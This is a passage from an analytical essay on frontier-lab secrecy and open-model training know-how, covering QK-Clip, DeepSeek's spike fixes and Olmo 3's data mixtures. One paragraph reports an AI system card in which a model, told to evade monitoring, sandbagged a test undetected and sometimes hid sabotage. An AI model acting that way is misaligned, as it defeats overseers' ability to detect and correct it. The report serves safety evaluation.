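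The total score is also a poor measure of how much know-how a company shares. A company can gain points for reporting its water use, its protections for whistleblowers or its largest government contracts, none of which would help anyone train a model. None of the 100 indicators covers failed experiments. DeepSeek scored only 32, although it publishes its training methods in unusual detail. IBM, which scored 95, does not make frontier models.

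Google and OpenAI scored zero on the group of indicators covering basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, and some things that OpenAI did not. Most companies scored badly on disclosing the sources and contents of their training data.

That includes the companies whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points overall, compared with 36 for the middle group, which includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe, though a few developers, such as the non-profit Ai2, do publish theirs. So if data mixtures are valuable secrets, open-weight developers have some too, and one that wants another's data recipe has to work it out, much as it would OpenAI's.

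Researchers also make less of their work public when they move to industry. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020, when talent was moving to the top technology firms. They compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Those who moved then published less, and the economists estimate that this resulted in about 1,000 fewer public AI papers a year and 2,000 fewer in the rest of computer science.

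Comparing accepted and rejected authors provides good evidence that publishing helps people get hired. It does not by itself show how much they would have published if they had stayed at a university, and some may have moved because they were tired of writing papers. The period studied also ends before GPT-4, so the drop in publishing was already large while the big labs were still fairly open. Later rules may have increased the drop, because a researcher who joins a frontier lab now probably has less freedom to publish than one who joined in 2015.

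### What the labs still publish

Safety research is the main exception. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than its predecessor's. When OpenAI's testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI also describes part of how it made the model harder to manipulate, using an idea that another developer could adopt. An automated attacker writes malicious instructions, and the model learns to resist them.

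The labs also publish what their models produce. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but OpenAI has not described how it made the model. Competitors still learn from the manuscripts that a model can do mathematics at this level, which may lead them to invest in trying, as GPT-3 led DeepMind and Google to train larger models.

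### Secrecy inside the labs

Employees may not have access to everything either. After its models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. For GPT-6 Astra, it encrypted the saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and at first limited the model's use within the company. OpenAI's stated reason was safety, since the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems.

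These measures protect the weights more than the know-how. An engineer who cannot open a saved copy of the model may still remember which data mixture worked. To protect the know-how too, a lab would have to split the work so that each employee knew only part of the method. A rival that hired one employee would then learn only that part, and might need to hire most of a team to learn the rest. But the lab would also learn less from its own experiments, because a researcher on one project could repeat an experiment that had already failed on another.

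Contracts can restrict what employees say in public, but the best-known recent dispute is about criticism rather than methods. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the clauses at issue as lifelong bans on criticising the company, so removing them would not allow anyone to publish a training recipe. Google replied that it does not apply the clauses to former employees and has already changed new employees' contracts.

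### The labs' reasons and their critics

Competition is the easier of OpenAI's two reasons to assess. If a lab spends a large sum finding out which methods work and then publishes them, its rivals benefit without spending the money. The safety reason is that a published method could help someone build an equally dangerous model with fewer precautions. That argument was fairly speculative for GPT-4, but it is stronger for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for its hacking abilities. It is especially strong if whoever uses the method plans to release the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

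But safety cannot justify everything the labs withhold. It does not explain why DeepMind would hold back a paper in which Gemini compares badly with a rival, and it has little to do with which publishers have licensed text to a lab.

Copyright may explain more of the labs' silence about their training data. Wan and colleagues mention the lawsuits over such data, including one that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources would give other claimants evidence. A lab might therefore hide its data even if it thought the mixture was ordinary, so its secrecy is weak evidence that the data puts it ahead.

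Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules mark "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She doubted that DeepMind would release something as important as AlphaFold so readily under them. AlphaFold is a questionable example, since the reported restrictions mostly concern Gemini and its competitors, and AlphaFold reveals little about either. Her wider point is stronger, because researchers outside the labs used to build on DeepMind's papers, and the public loses whatever they would have made from the papers that no longer appear.

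Wan and colleagues want openness mainly so that outsiders can hold companies to account, reduce harm and compete. They expect market forces to do little to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is worst, and suggest that governments may have to step in. Labs could disclose much of what they ask for without giving away know-how. For example, OpenAI could report its energy use or its policy on government contracts without helping a competitor. The conflict is over a smaller set of facts, chiefly the data mixture, the training methods and the compute spent on experiments, where disclosure would inform rivals as well as regulators.

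### Whether the decline widened the lag

The lag has not clearly grown since OpenAI stopped describing its models. Outsiders waited two years for the weights of a model like GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published its design and data mixture. An open-weight model matched o1-preview, whose training method OpenAI had kept secret, after 8.5 months. The latest general estimates of the lag are three or four months. The rise in the average lag reported by Epoch AI is only weak evidence of a trend.

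This counts against a strong version of the know-how explanation, in which followers need the details that the labs now withhold and cannot get them any other way. If that were true, the lag should have grown well beyond a few months in the three and a half years since the GPT-4 report. Withholding those details could still have a smaller effect. There are more followers now, with far more compute than EleutherAI had, and they can train on the outputs of closed models, so they might have closed the gap entirely if the labs had kept publishing as they did in 2020.

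EleutherAI saved about a month by using GPT-3's published settings, which gives a rough idea of how much secrecy delays followers. If secrecy delays a follower by a month per model today, a four-month lag would be three months under the labs' earlier publishing practices. The available measurements are too imprecise to detect a change that small. The true delay could easily be longer, because a modern model goes through several stages of training and a follower has to find good settings for each.

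The lack of published papers might also cost followers money instead of time. A follower with no paper to copy can run more experiments at once and finish on the same date, but it spends more on compute. This would fit with the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The lag could therefore hold steady while keeping up gets more expensive, which a well-funded company can afford but a university cannot.

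But once one follower has worked out a method and published it, as DeepSeek has done several times, the others can learn it from that paper instead of each rediscovering what OpenAI or Google never published.

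## Kimi K2: keeping a very large training run stable

In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with just over a trillion parameters, and published its method for keeping the training run stable. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi K2* that pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens produced no loss spikes. Meta's engineers had intervened dozens of times to get OPT-175B, a model one-sixth the size, through a much shorter run. Moonshot is a follower, so it had either obtained the frontier labs' know-how about large runs or worked out enough for itself.

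Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 384 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The model uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so training and running it takes much less compute than if it used them all. Most of the largest open-weight models now use this design.

### Why large runs fail

Some failures come from broken machines. Llama 3 405B's training run, on about 16,000 chips, had a failure about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a team with eight chips would wait more than eight months for its first failure, so it would learn little about handling them from small experiments. But the remedies are no longer hard to find. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), part of the Argonne course, sets aside about half an hour for getting a run started and an hour for keeping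 it running.

Software faults can be harder to notice because the run may continue. When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, the model was doing worse than the team expected after about a trillion tokens. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that the team had split the model's weight matrices across several chips and given the random number generator on each chip the same starting value, or seed, when the seeds should have been different. The fix was small (adding the chip's number to the seed), but the team had to restart the run from the beginning.

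An experiment on a single chip could not have revealed this mistake, since there would have been no other chip to share a seed with. Another of SmolLM3's faults depended on the length of the run. The program that fed text to the model built an index that grew with every step, and training kept slowing down until the team replaced the program. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* puts the team's experiments and debugging at more than 160,000 chip-hours, over half as many as the final run on 11 trillion tokens used. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes most published reports because they "only show what worked".

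Loss spikes are more difficult to explain. One simple mechanism is overshooting. If the loss forms a plain valley-shaped curve, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by

1 − ηc

where η is the learning rate and c measures how sharply the valley curves. If ηc is 1.9, the factor is −0.9, so the step lands on the opposite side of the valley but 10% closer to the bottom. If ηc is 2.1, the factor is −1.1. Every step then lands 10% further away, and the loss climbs.

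The review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes a two-parameter model whose loss rises tenfold in two steps in this way before the model settles in a flatter part of the valley. Nobody has established whether spikes in large runs have the same cause. The review lists other possible causes, including attention that narrows too far and the behaviour of the standard training method at large scale.

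Bad data may also cause loss spikes. When the loss spiked during training of Google's PaLM, the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and skipped some of the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) eliminated the major spikes in a small model by skipping as little as 0.2% of the tokens, but the model then learned less well overall. The paper also found no consistent pattern in which tokens caused the spikes, so a team could not filter those tokens out in advance.

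### How Muon made attention scores grow

Moonshot's main stability problem came from its newer optimizer, Muon. An optimizer is the part of the training program that calculates how to change the weights after each batch. The usual one, AdamW, calculates the change to each weight separately. Moonshot chose Muon because good text is scarce and the company wanted its model to learn more from each token. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon had substantially outperformed AdamW with the same compute, model size and amount of data.

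Muon updates each matrix of weights as a whole. A proposed change to a matrix usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. If its strengths in three directions were 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon would make them roughly equal, so that the matrix also changes substantially in the weaker directions. It then rescales the whole change to about the size AdamW would have used.

The side effect appeared in the model's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. For each token, a head calculates a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 6 and 4 give shares of 88% and 12%, but with scores ten times as large, 60 and 40, the second token's share falls to about two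 billionths. Very large scores therefore give one token almost the entire share.

When Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion parameters using plain Muon, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Bai and colleagues write that scores this large usually make training unstable, causing large loss spikes and sometimes a run that never recovers. In a blog post, *QK-Clip*, one of the developers recalls that the problem appeared when Moonshot used Muon on models with more than 100 billion parameters, which does not quite match the report. Either way, a team that had tried Muon only on much smaller models could easily have missed it.

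Moonshot tentatively suggests that because Muon's changes are strong in every direction, they may be more likely to line up with directions in which the weights are already large, and so make them larger still. Attention then compounds the growth because each score depends on the query weights multiplied by the key weights. If both double, the score quadruples.

Two existing remedies did not suit Kimi K2. One caps the attention scores after the model calculates them, but the underlying products of queries and keys can still grow. The other rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them, which requires the full keys. Kimi K2 uses a compressed form of attention, developed by DeepSeek, that saves memory by never producing the full keys when the finished model is running.

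### How QK-Clip works

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights themselves. After each update, the training program checks the largest score S that each head produced in that batch and compares it with a threshold τ. It then calculates a factor and multiplies the head's query weights W_q and key weights W_k by its square root:

γ = min(1, τ / S)

W_q ← √γ × W_q

W_k ← √γ × W_k

For Kimi K2, Moonshot set τ to 100. If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the program halves both sets of weights. Every score from that head on the same text then falls to a quarter of its former value, so 400 becomes 100 and 40 becomes 10. If a head's largest score is 60, γ is 1 and the program does not change its weights.

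The simplest version of the rule uses one factor for the whole model, so a single head with oversized scores would cause the program to shrink every head. Moonshot found that only a small share of heads had this problem and gave each head its own factor. But in Kimi K2's type of attention, all the heads in a layer share the part of the key that carries a token's position, so shrinking that part would disturb the normal heads too. The program therefore leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the problem head's query by the full γ. In the example, that part of the score still falls to a quarter, because multiplying the query by a quarter has the same effect as multiplying both the query and the key by a half.

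Bai and colleagues tested whether clipping did any harm by training two versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, one with an unusually strict threshold of 30. Their losses were almost identical. In the full run, 12.7% of Kimi K2's heads needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. At 67 million tokens per step, all the clipping therefore happened within the first 4.7 trillion tokens, about 30% of the run.

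Moonshot's claim of a spike-free run is credible because it published the unsmoothed loss for every step except the very beginning. It is less certain how much QK-Clip contributed. There is strong evidence that it controls attention scores, which went past 1,000 in the smaller model and stayed at or below 100 in Kimi K2. But a fair test of its effect on spikes would require a second trillion-parameter run without it, which hardly anyone would pay for.

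### What went wrong in later models

DeepSeek also trained its V4 models with Muon, but it had a different problem. The larger model, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an attention design that lets the model rescale queries and keys directly, so DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip. The training loss still spiked, and going back to an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily.

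DeepSeek's engineers noticed that the spikes always came with unusually large values, or outliers, in the expert layers. The router seemed to make the outliers worse. They found two remedies. The first limits the two quantities that each expert multiplies together, keeping one between −10 and 10 and capping the other at 10. DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication for this method, so at least one useful stability technique reached a Chinese follower through a frontier lab's published work.

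The second remedy, Anticipatory Routing, picks the experts for each batch with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters and uses the current parameters for everything else. This breaks the loop in which outliers affect the router and the router's choices produce more outliers. It makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek uses it only when a spike occurs. An automatic system then rolls training back a short way, switches the method on for a period and returns to normal training. The overall slowdown is negligible. DeepSeek admits it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

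Moonshot also encountered outliers in the experts when it trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the path through the experts involves almost four matrix multiplications in a row, and that at this size the values start to grow out of control. Moonshot added a step that rescales them and replaced the experts' activation function with one that has a soft ceiling. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, gives the ceiling as 4 × 25 = 100. DeepSeek's clamps imply nearly the same ceiling, because the two quantities it limits to 10 are multiplied together.

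| Model | What grew too large | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Attention scores | Shrink the query and key weights of any head that scores over 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Values inside the experts | Clamp them; after a spike, pick experts with older parameters |
| Kimi K3 | Values inside the experts | Rescale them and cap them smoothly at 100 |

Kimi K3 also had a problem with numerical range. Chips calculate faster in number formats that use less memory, but these formats have less precision or a smaller range. One part of Kimi K3's attention divides by a quantity that can shrink so close to zero that the result is too large to store. Its predecessor avoided this with a slower calculation. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the report, describes how Moonshot limited the shrinkage to a factor of e⁵ per token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the result can't exceed e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which is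 below the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the faster calculation works everywhere.

A fourth problem came from Kimi K3's image-processing component rather than from the model's size. Moonshot first tried the common choice of a component already trained on pictures and captions, but the updates to it kept spiking. Training the component from scratch along with the rest of the model was steadier and gave equally good results on image tests.

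### How quickly the methods spread

QK-Clip went from a company's private solution to a standard tool in less than a year. Bai and colleagues set out the whole optimizer in 18 lines, which a competent engineer could turn into a working program. By March 2026, NVIDIA's public Megatron software included a fast version, described in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model whose developers used QK-Clip.

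Getting it to run efficiently took more work than you would expect from the 18 lines. SandAI's *Support Muon QK-Clip* points out that the program has to track the largest score in an attention matrix, and the Motif team lists doing this with little overhead among its engineering problems. But good engineers can solve these problems once they know what they are trying to build.

Other settings have spread as well. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compares large open mixture-of-experts models whose developers have disclosed their recipes, and finds that they have converged on Muon and on similar values for several other settings. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were trained with the same peak learning rate, which was reduced to a tenth of that value by the end of the main run. Followers also use each other's negative results. Moonshot found that doubling the number of attention heads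 lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2%, while the finished model would need 83% more computation on long inputs. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cites Moonshot's findings. It describes a Korean model whose developers had about 70 days on 512 chips and chose the same number of heads, 64.

A published recipe can still depend on conditions its inventors did not plan. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to luck. The public training software available at the time happened to divide the optimizer's data among chips in a way that suited Muon, and newer versions no longer do so. Kimi K2 also had few of the very large matrices that make Muon slow. A team that copied the algorithm exactly but used newer software or a different model design could find Muon much slower. The transformer in Collins's laser was a similar hidden condition, but in Muon's case someone outside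 Moonshot worked out the conditions within about a year and wrote them down.

### What is still a matter of judgement

Loss spikes are easy to detect automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models unrelated to Kimi, counts a spike when the loss exceeds its median over the previous 1% of the run by more than five times its usual deviation from that median. The paper applies this rule to all of its pretraining runs and finds that spikes still occurred late in training.

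Deciding what to do about a spike is harder. During training of the biological models in *BioMatrix* (2026), the loss spiked several times and the team did nothing. Each time, the loss soon returned to its earlier path, and tests on copies of the models saved before and after the spikes showed no lasting damage. DeepSeek's spikes, however, kept coming back until it changed the training method. An engineer looking at the first spike of a new run can't be sure which kind it is, and risks wasting chip time by stopping for a harmless spike or wasting more by letting a harmful one continue.

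DeepSeek's account would help only partly with that decision. DeepSeek gives the exact limits for clamping, but describes the rollback only as short and the special routing mode as lasting "a certain period". It does not give the age of the older parameters that choose the experts. Another team could find working values by experiment, but would have to pay for the experiments. None of these developers has published anything like Meta's logbook for OPT-175B.

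Deciding how far to trust a small experiment also takes judgement. Moonshot stored some of Kimi K2's intermediate values in a compact 8-bit format after its tests showed no measurable harm. It did not calculate in 8 bits, which would have been faster, because a preliminary study had shown signs that this might make the model worse. Moonshot also split the model across chips in the same way for small and large experiments. Its stated reason was faster research, but the practice should also expose a fault like SmolLM3's before the main run.

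Better tools are replacing some of this judgement with procedure. Ordinary training software may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. DeepSeek rewrote much of its software so that repeating a calculation gives the same result down to the last bit. Engineers can then replay a spike and find the calculation that caused it, which Meta's team could not do in 2021.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Google had already solved the problems that Moonshot and DeepSeek met. If they had, it probably put them ahead by weeks rather than many months. SmolLM3's restart discarded training equal to about 9% of the final run's tokens. On a three-month run, a proportional loss would take about eight days to make up, plus the time spent looking for the fault. A team that never found the fault would lose far more, but the leading Chinese developers have evidently become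 good at finding such faults.

Kimi K2 still trailed the frontier, even though its pretraining had gone smoothly. On a test of fixing real software bugs, with several attempts allowed, it scored 71.6%, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 80.2%. Something other than unstable pretraining must explain that gap, perhaps the amount of compute, the choice of data or the reinforcement learning that followed.

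## Olmo 3: choosing a data mixture in public

Data choice may be one reason Kimi K2 still trailed the frontier after a smooth training run. Outsiders can't check, because open-weight developers publish far more about their training methods than about the text they train on. The fullest public account of choosing a data mixture comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025.

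The proportions can greatly affect how much training a model needs. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method Ai2 developed for Olmo 3 and test it on models with 1 billion parameters. A model trained on 64 kinds of text in proportion to the amount available took about 61,000 steps to reach its final score, while a carefully chosen mixture reduced that by about two-thirds, to about 20,000. However, the baseline model's proportions weren't chosen at all, and any serious developer already does better than that.

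### What open-weight developers disclose

The developers of the leading Chinese models disclose the total amount of training text and parts of the later training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists how much text some of them used to teach their models to handle long documents, with 123 billion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 400 billion for Kimi K2 and 840 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1. A follower could copy those amounts but would still not know which texts to use, or how much of the main training run should be code. For Qwen 3 32B, Alibaba has not even released the base model, the version before it is trained to reason and answer questions.

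Ai2 released the 6 trillion tokens in its pretraining mixture and the 9 trillion it selected them from. It also published the programs that cleaned the text, the training code, the logs and copies of the models saved during training. Anyone who doubts one of Ai2's choices can change it and train again, though few could afford this at full scale.

Hidden data also makes other people's research harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most open experiments on reinforcement learning start from models whose earlier training data is secret. If that data included the test questions, apparent gains from reinforcement learning may come partly from memorized answers.

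### Cleaning the text

Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. It used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages in other languages, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-duplicates, such as the same article under a different header, left 9.8 billion, less than 4% of the original number. Ai2 then removed passages of at least 500 bytes that recurred across the collection, such as menus and footers, which cut the remaining text by 14%.

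Two small classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. This let Ai2 bring back some repetition. In one example from the report, Ai2 leaves out the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. Ettinger and colleagues found that this worked better than taking one copy of every page above a quality threshold, at least when good text was scarce.

### Predicting scores from proportions

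To choose the proportions, Ai2 trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens drawn from a different random mixture. As a rule of thumb, it trained five models for each kind of text in the mixture. Models this small do no better than chance on many tests of mathematics and code, so Ai2 measured how much probability each one gave to the correct answer. It expressed this in bits per byte, where a lower score means a higher probability.

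For each test, a program then fitted a curve to the results:

predicted score = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m kinds of text, and c and the a's are fitted constants. A negative a means more of the corresponding kind of text should improve the score. Once every test has a curve, a computer can search for the mixture with the best predicted average score without training any more models.

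The search needs a limit, because it could otherwise choose a mixture that requires more code than exists. If N tokens of some text are available, the full run needs R tokens, and no text may appear more than k times, then that text can make up at most kN/R of the mixture. Ai2 set k at roughly 4 to 7. Chen and colleagues also found that the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice. They got better results by penalising mixtures far from the natural proportions, because the fitted curves are least reliable there.

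| Source | Tokens available | Share of what was available | Share of the mixture | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with their original mathematical notation | 21 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
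| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The search weighted the web pages heavily toward science and software. In models with 1 billion parameters, the new balance of topics improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte, and the largest gain on a single test was 0.209. Scores got worse on 13 of the 54 tests, by at most 0.035.

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 120 of the small runs (enough for 24 topics) take less than 0.01% of the compute Ai2 used to pretrain its 32-billion-parameter model. The bigger problem was that the datasets kept changing while the team worked. Ai2 froze the proportions it had already found, treated that whole mixture as a single source, and searched only for the shares of whatever was new. In a simulated project with five such changes, this kept 95% of the benefit with 216 small runs instead of 832.

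### How the best small mixture can mislead

Suppose a team has only web text, code and mathematics, with shares w, c and m, and that its small runs fit this formula (the numbers are invented):

loss = 1 + 0.04/w + 0.04/c + 0.01/m

The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, which are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The best mixture is therefore 40% web, 40% code and 20% mathematics, with a loss of 1.25. If the full run needs 800 billion tokens, and the team has 50 billion tokens of code and is willing to use them four times, code can be at most 25% of the mixture. The best mixture is then 50% web, 25% code and 25% mathematics, and the loss rises to 1.28.

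Now suppose that code is plentiful again, but the team is training a much larger model, which finds code easy and still has a lot to learn from the web:

loss = 1 + 0.0225/w + 0.0025/c + 0.0025/m

The best mixture is now 60% web, 20% code and 20% mathematics, with a loss of 1.0625. The mixture that did best at small scale gives 1.075. The team would have rejected the best mixture based on the small runs, because in the first formula 60/20/20 gives a loss of 1.32 and looks clearly worse than 40/40/20.

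Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found evidence that this happens in real models. They fitted a formula of this general kind that includes model size, and found that as models grew, the best mixture had more general knowledge and less mathematics and code. They then trained a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active for each token, on several mixtures. The mixture adjusted for size averaged 53.2% on seven tests. The one chosen on small models averaged 51.4%, which was still better than the 49.6% for a mixture picked by hand after trying many recipes on the large model itself.

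Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether mixtures chosen on small models suit larger ones. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), a mixture adjusted for a 700-million-parameter model beat the one that had been best at 200 million. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture found on an 8-billion-parameter model carried over well to a 16-billion-parameter model and beat a hand-tuned alternative, though doubling the size is a fairly easy test. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) notes that few studies have systematically examined when such results transfer.

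Ai2 went from test models with 30 million parameters to a final model with 32 billion, about a thousand times larger. Chen and colleagues checked only the step from 30 million to 1 billion. Models of those two sizes ranked mixtures in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), while models with 1 million parameters were much less reliable at predicting the 1-billion ranking (0.73). Nobody has shown that Ai2's mixture is the best one at 32 billion, which would take several full runs. Pretraining and the later base-model stages took Ai2 about 47 days for a single run, mostly on 1,024 chips. A frontier lab could afford to test mixtures on much larger models, and might then learn something about proportions that Ai2 could not have learned from its small ones.

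### Changing the mixture late in training

After pretraining, Ai2 trained the model on 100 billion tokens from a much richer mixture, in a stage called midtraining. Its previous model, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also used a special late mixture, and Olmo 3 extends the idea from mathematics to code, general questions and worked examples of reasoning. Saving the best text for late in training makes sense because there is too little of it to make much difference if mixed into the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

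Ai2 tested each candidate dataset by training an existing model further on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text. It compared the result with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text, which separates the effect of the new data from the effect of training for longer. For mathematics, the team tested 25 sources in 80 of these short runs and kept five of the sources. Ai2 then tested whole mixtures in five rounds of longer runs.

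This stage raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.4 to 69.7 on mathematics and from 29.8 to 39.7 on code. Ai2 ran the stage twice and averaged the two models' weights, which improved the mathematics score by up to 4 points over a single run. The next stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, lowered the mathematics score to 61.4.

No single mixture was best at everything. When Ai2 replaced the question-and-answer data with mathematics, code and reasoning data, a test model scored 3.5 points higher on mathematics and 4.4 higher on code than with the final mixture, but 7.2 points lower on general questions. A rival's data mixture would therefore be less useful to a team that wanted a different kind of model.

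Ettinger and colleagues also report what didn't work. The balance of web topics they had chosen for pretraining brought no improvement in midtraining, so they went back to the natural balance. In another experiment, they trained on text that included the special markers separating a user's turn from the model's. The model began to produce these markers in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. A team that knew this in advance could skip the experiment and avoid a confusing result.

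### How Olmo 3 compared with models of its size

Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think 32B in December 2025, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The model beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on 7 of 16 tests. It scored higher on a test of following precise instructions (68.1 to 37.3) and a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9), but lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3) and one of the programming tests (83.3 to 90.2).

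Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about one-sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperforms the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks. That is true but generous, since it lost on most of the tests. Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrows the gap.

The mixture does not account for all of the sixfold saving, either. Ai2 labels more than half of the midtraining tokens as synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote many of the reasoning examples, and an Alibaba model rewrote web pages about mathematics. Epoch AI therefore treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound on what Ai2's methods saved. Before its final reasoning training, Olmo 3 trailed Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 32B on mathematics, code and both groups of multiple-choice questions, but was clearly better at answering questions in its own words.

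Ai2's later releases, including Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo, have not moved closer to frontier models in size. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 30 November 2026) announced five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for researchers with modest compute.

### Know-how, compute and the text itself

Olmo 3 is good evidence that a team can write down most of what it knows about choosing data. The formulas, the limits on repetition and many of the failures are public. However, Chen and colleagues have no general rule for deciding which old proportions to search again when new data arrives, and say that the choice may need expertise. Adding code was a fairly obvious reason to reconsider the proportion of web pages about software, but other cases may be less obvious.

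The Olmo 3 release is a weaker test of whether secret mixtures keep the frontier labs ahead, because Ai2 disclosed its own recipe and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much better OpenAI's is. If the leading open-weight developers already had mixtures as good as Ai2's, they had little to learn from the release, and the lag would have stayed the same whether or not the frontier labs knew more.

Ai2's lack of compute is much easier to see. It made Olmo 3 Think 32B on 1,024 chips in 56 days, which would have cost about $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, about a hundred times as many. If a frontier lab's data mixture improved on Ai2's by as much as Ai2's improved on making no choice at all, the gain would be a factor of about three. This comparison is rough, because the threefold gain comes from small models and the chips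 are of different kinds, but a better mixture could hardly have made Olmo 3 a frontier model.

The compute gap between the frontier labs and their best-funded followers is much smaller, perhaps tenfold. With a gap of that size, a threefold advantage in data would matter a good deal.

A larger developer that copied Ai2's proportions would run out of text. In a run of 33 trillion tokens, the length of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, Ai2's 137 billion tokens of code could fill only about 3% of the mixture even if each appeared seven times. To keep the share at 6.9%, the developer would have to find or generate more code. The frontier labs have private sources of data, including licensed text, users' conversations and examples written by paid experts. These can put a lab ahead even if everyone knows how to choose a mixture, and an engineer who left for a rival could not legally take them.

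Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory is less developed for the last stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, so Ai2 had to run each of those stages several times to find settings that suited the model.

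## DAPO and ScaleRL: working out reinforcement learning recipes

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a report describing how it trained its reasoning model R1, which OpenAI had not done for o1. Other teams that followed the description got much worse results. Several of them then worked out what was missing and published it, often with a figure for how much each detail improved results.

### How GRPO works

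Reinforcement learning is simplest on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with one numerical answer. Most open recipes for such tasks build on GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods usually trained a second model to predict how well an answer would score, then compared the actual score with the prediction. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of several answers sampled for the same question. In DeepSeek's first experiment, GRPO raised a small model's scores on four mathematics tests by 4 to 6 points.

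If answer i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

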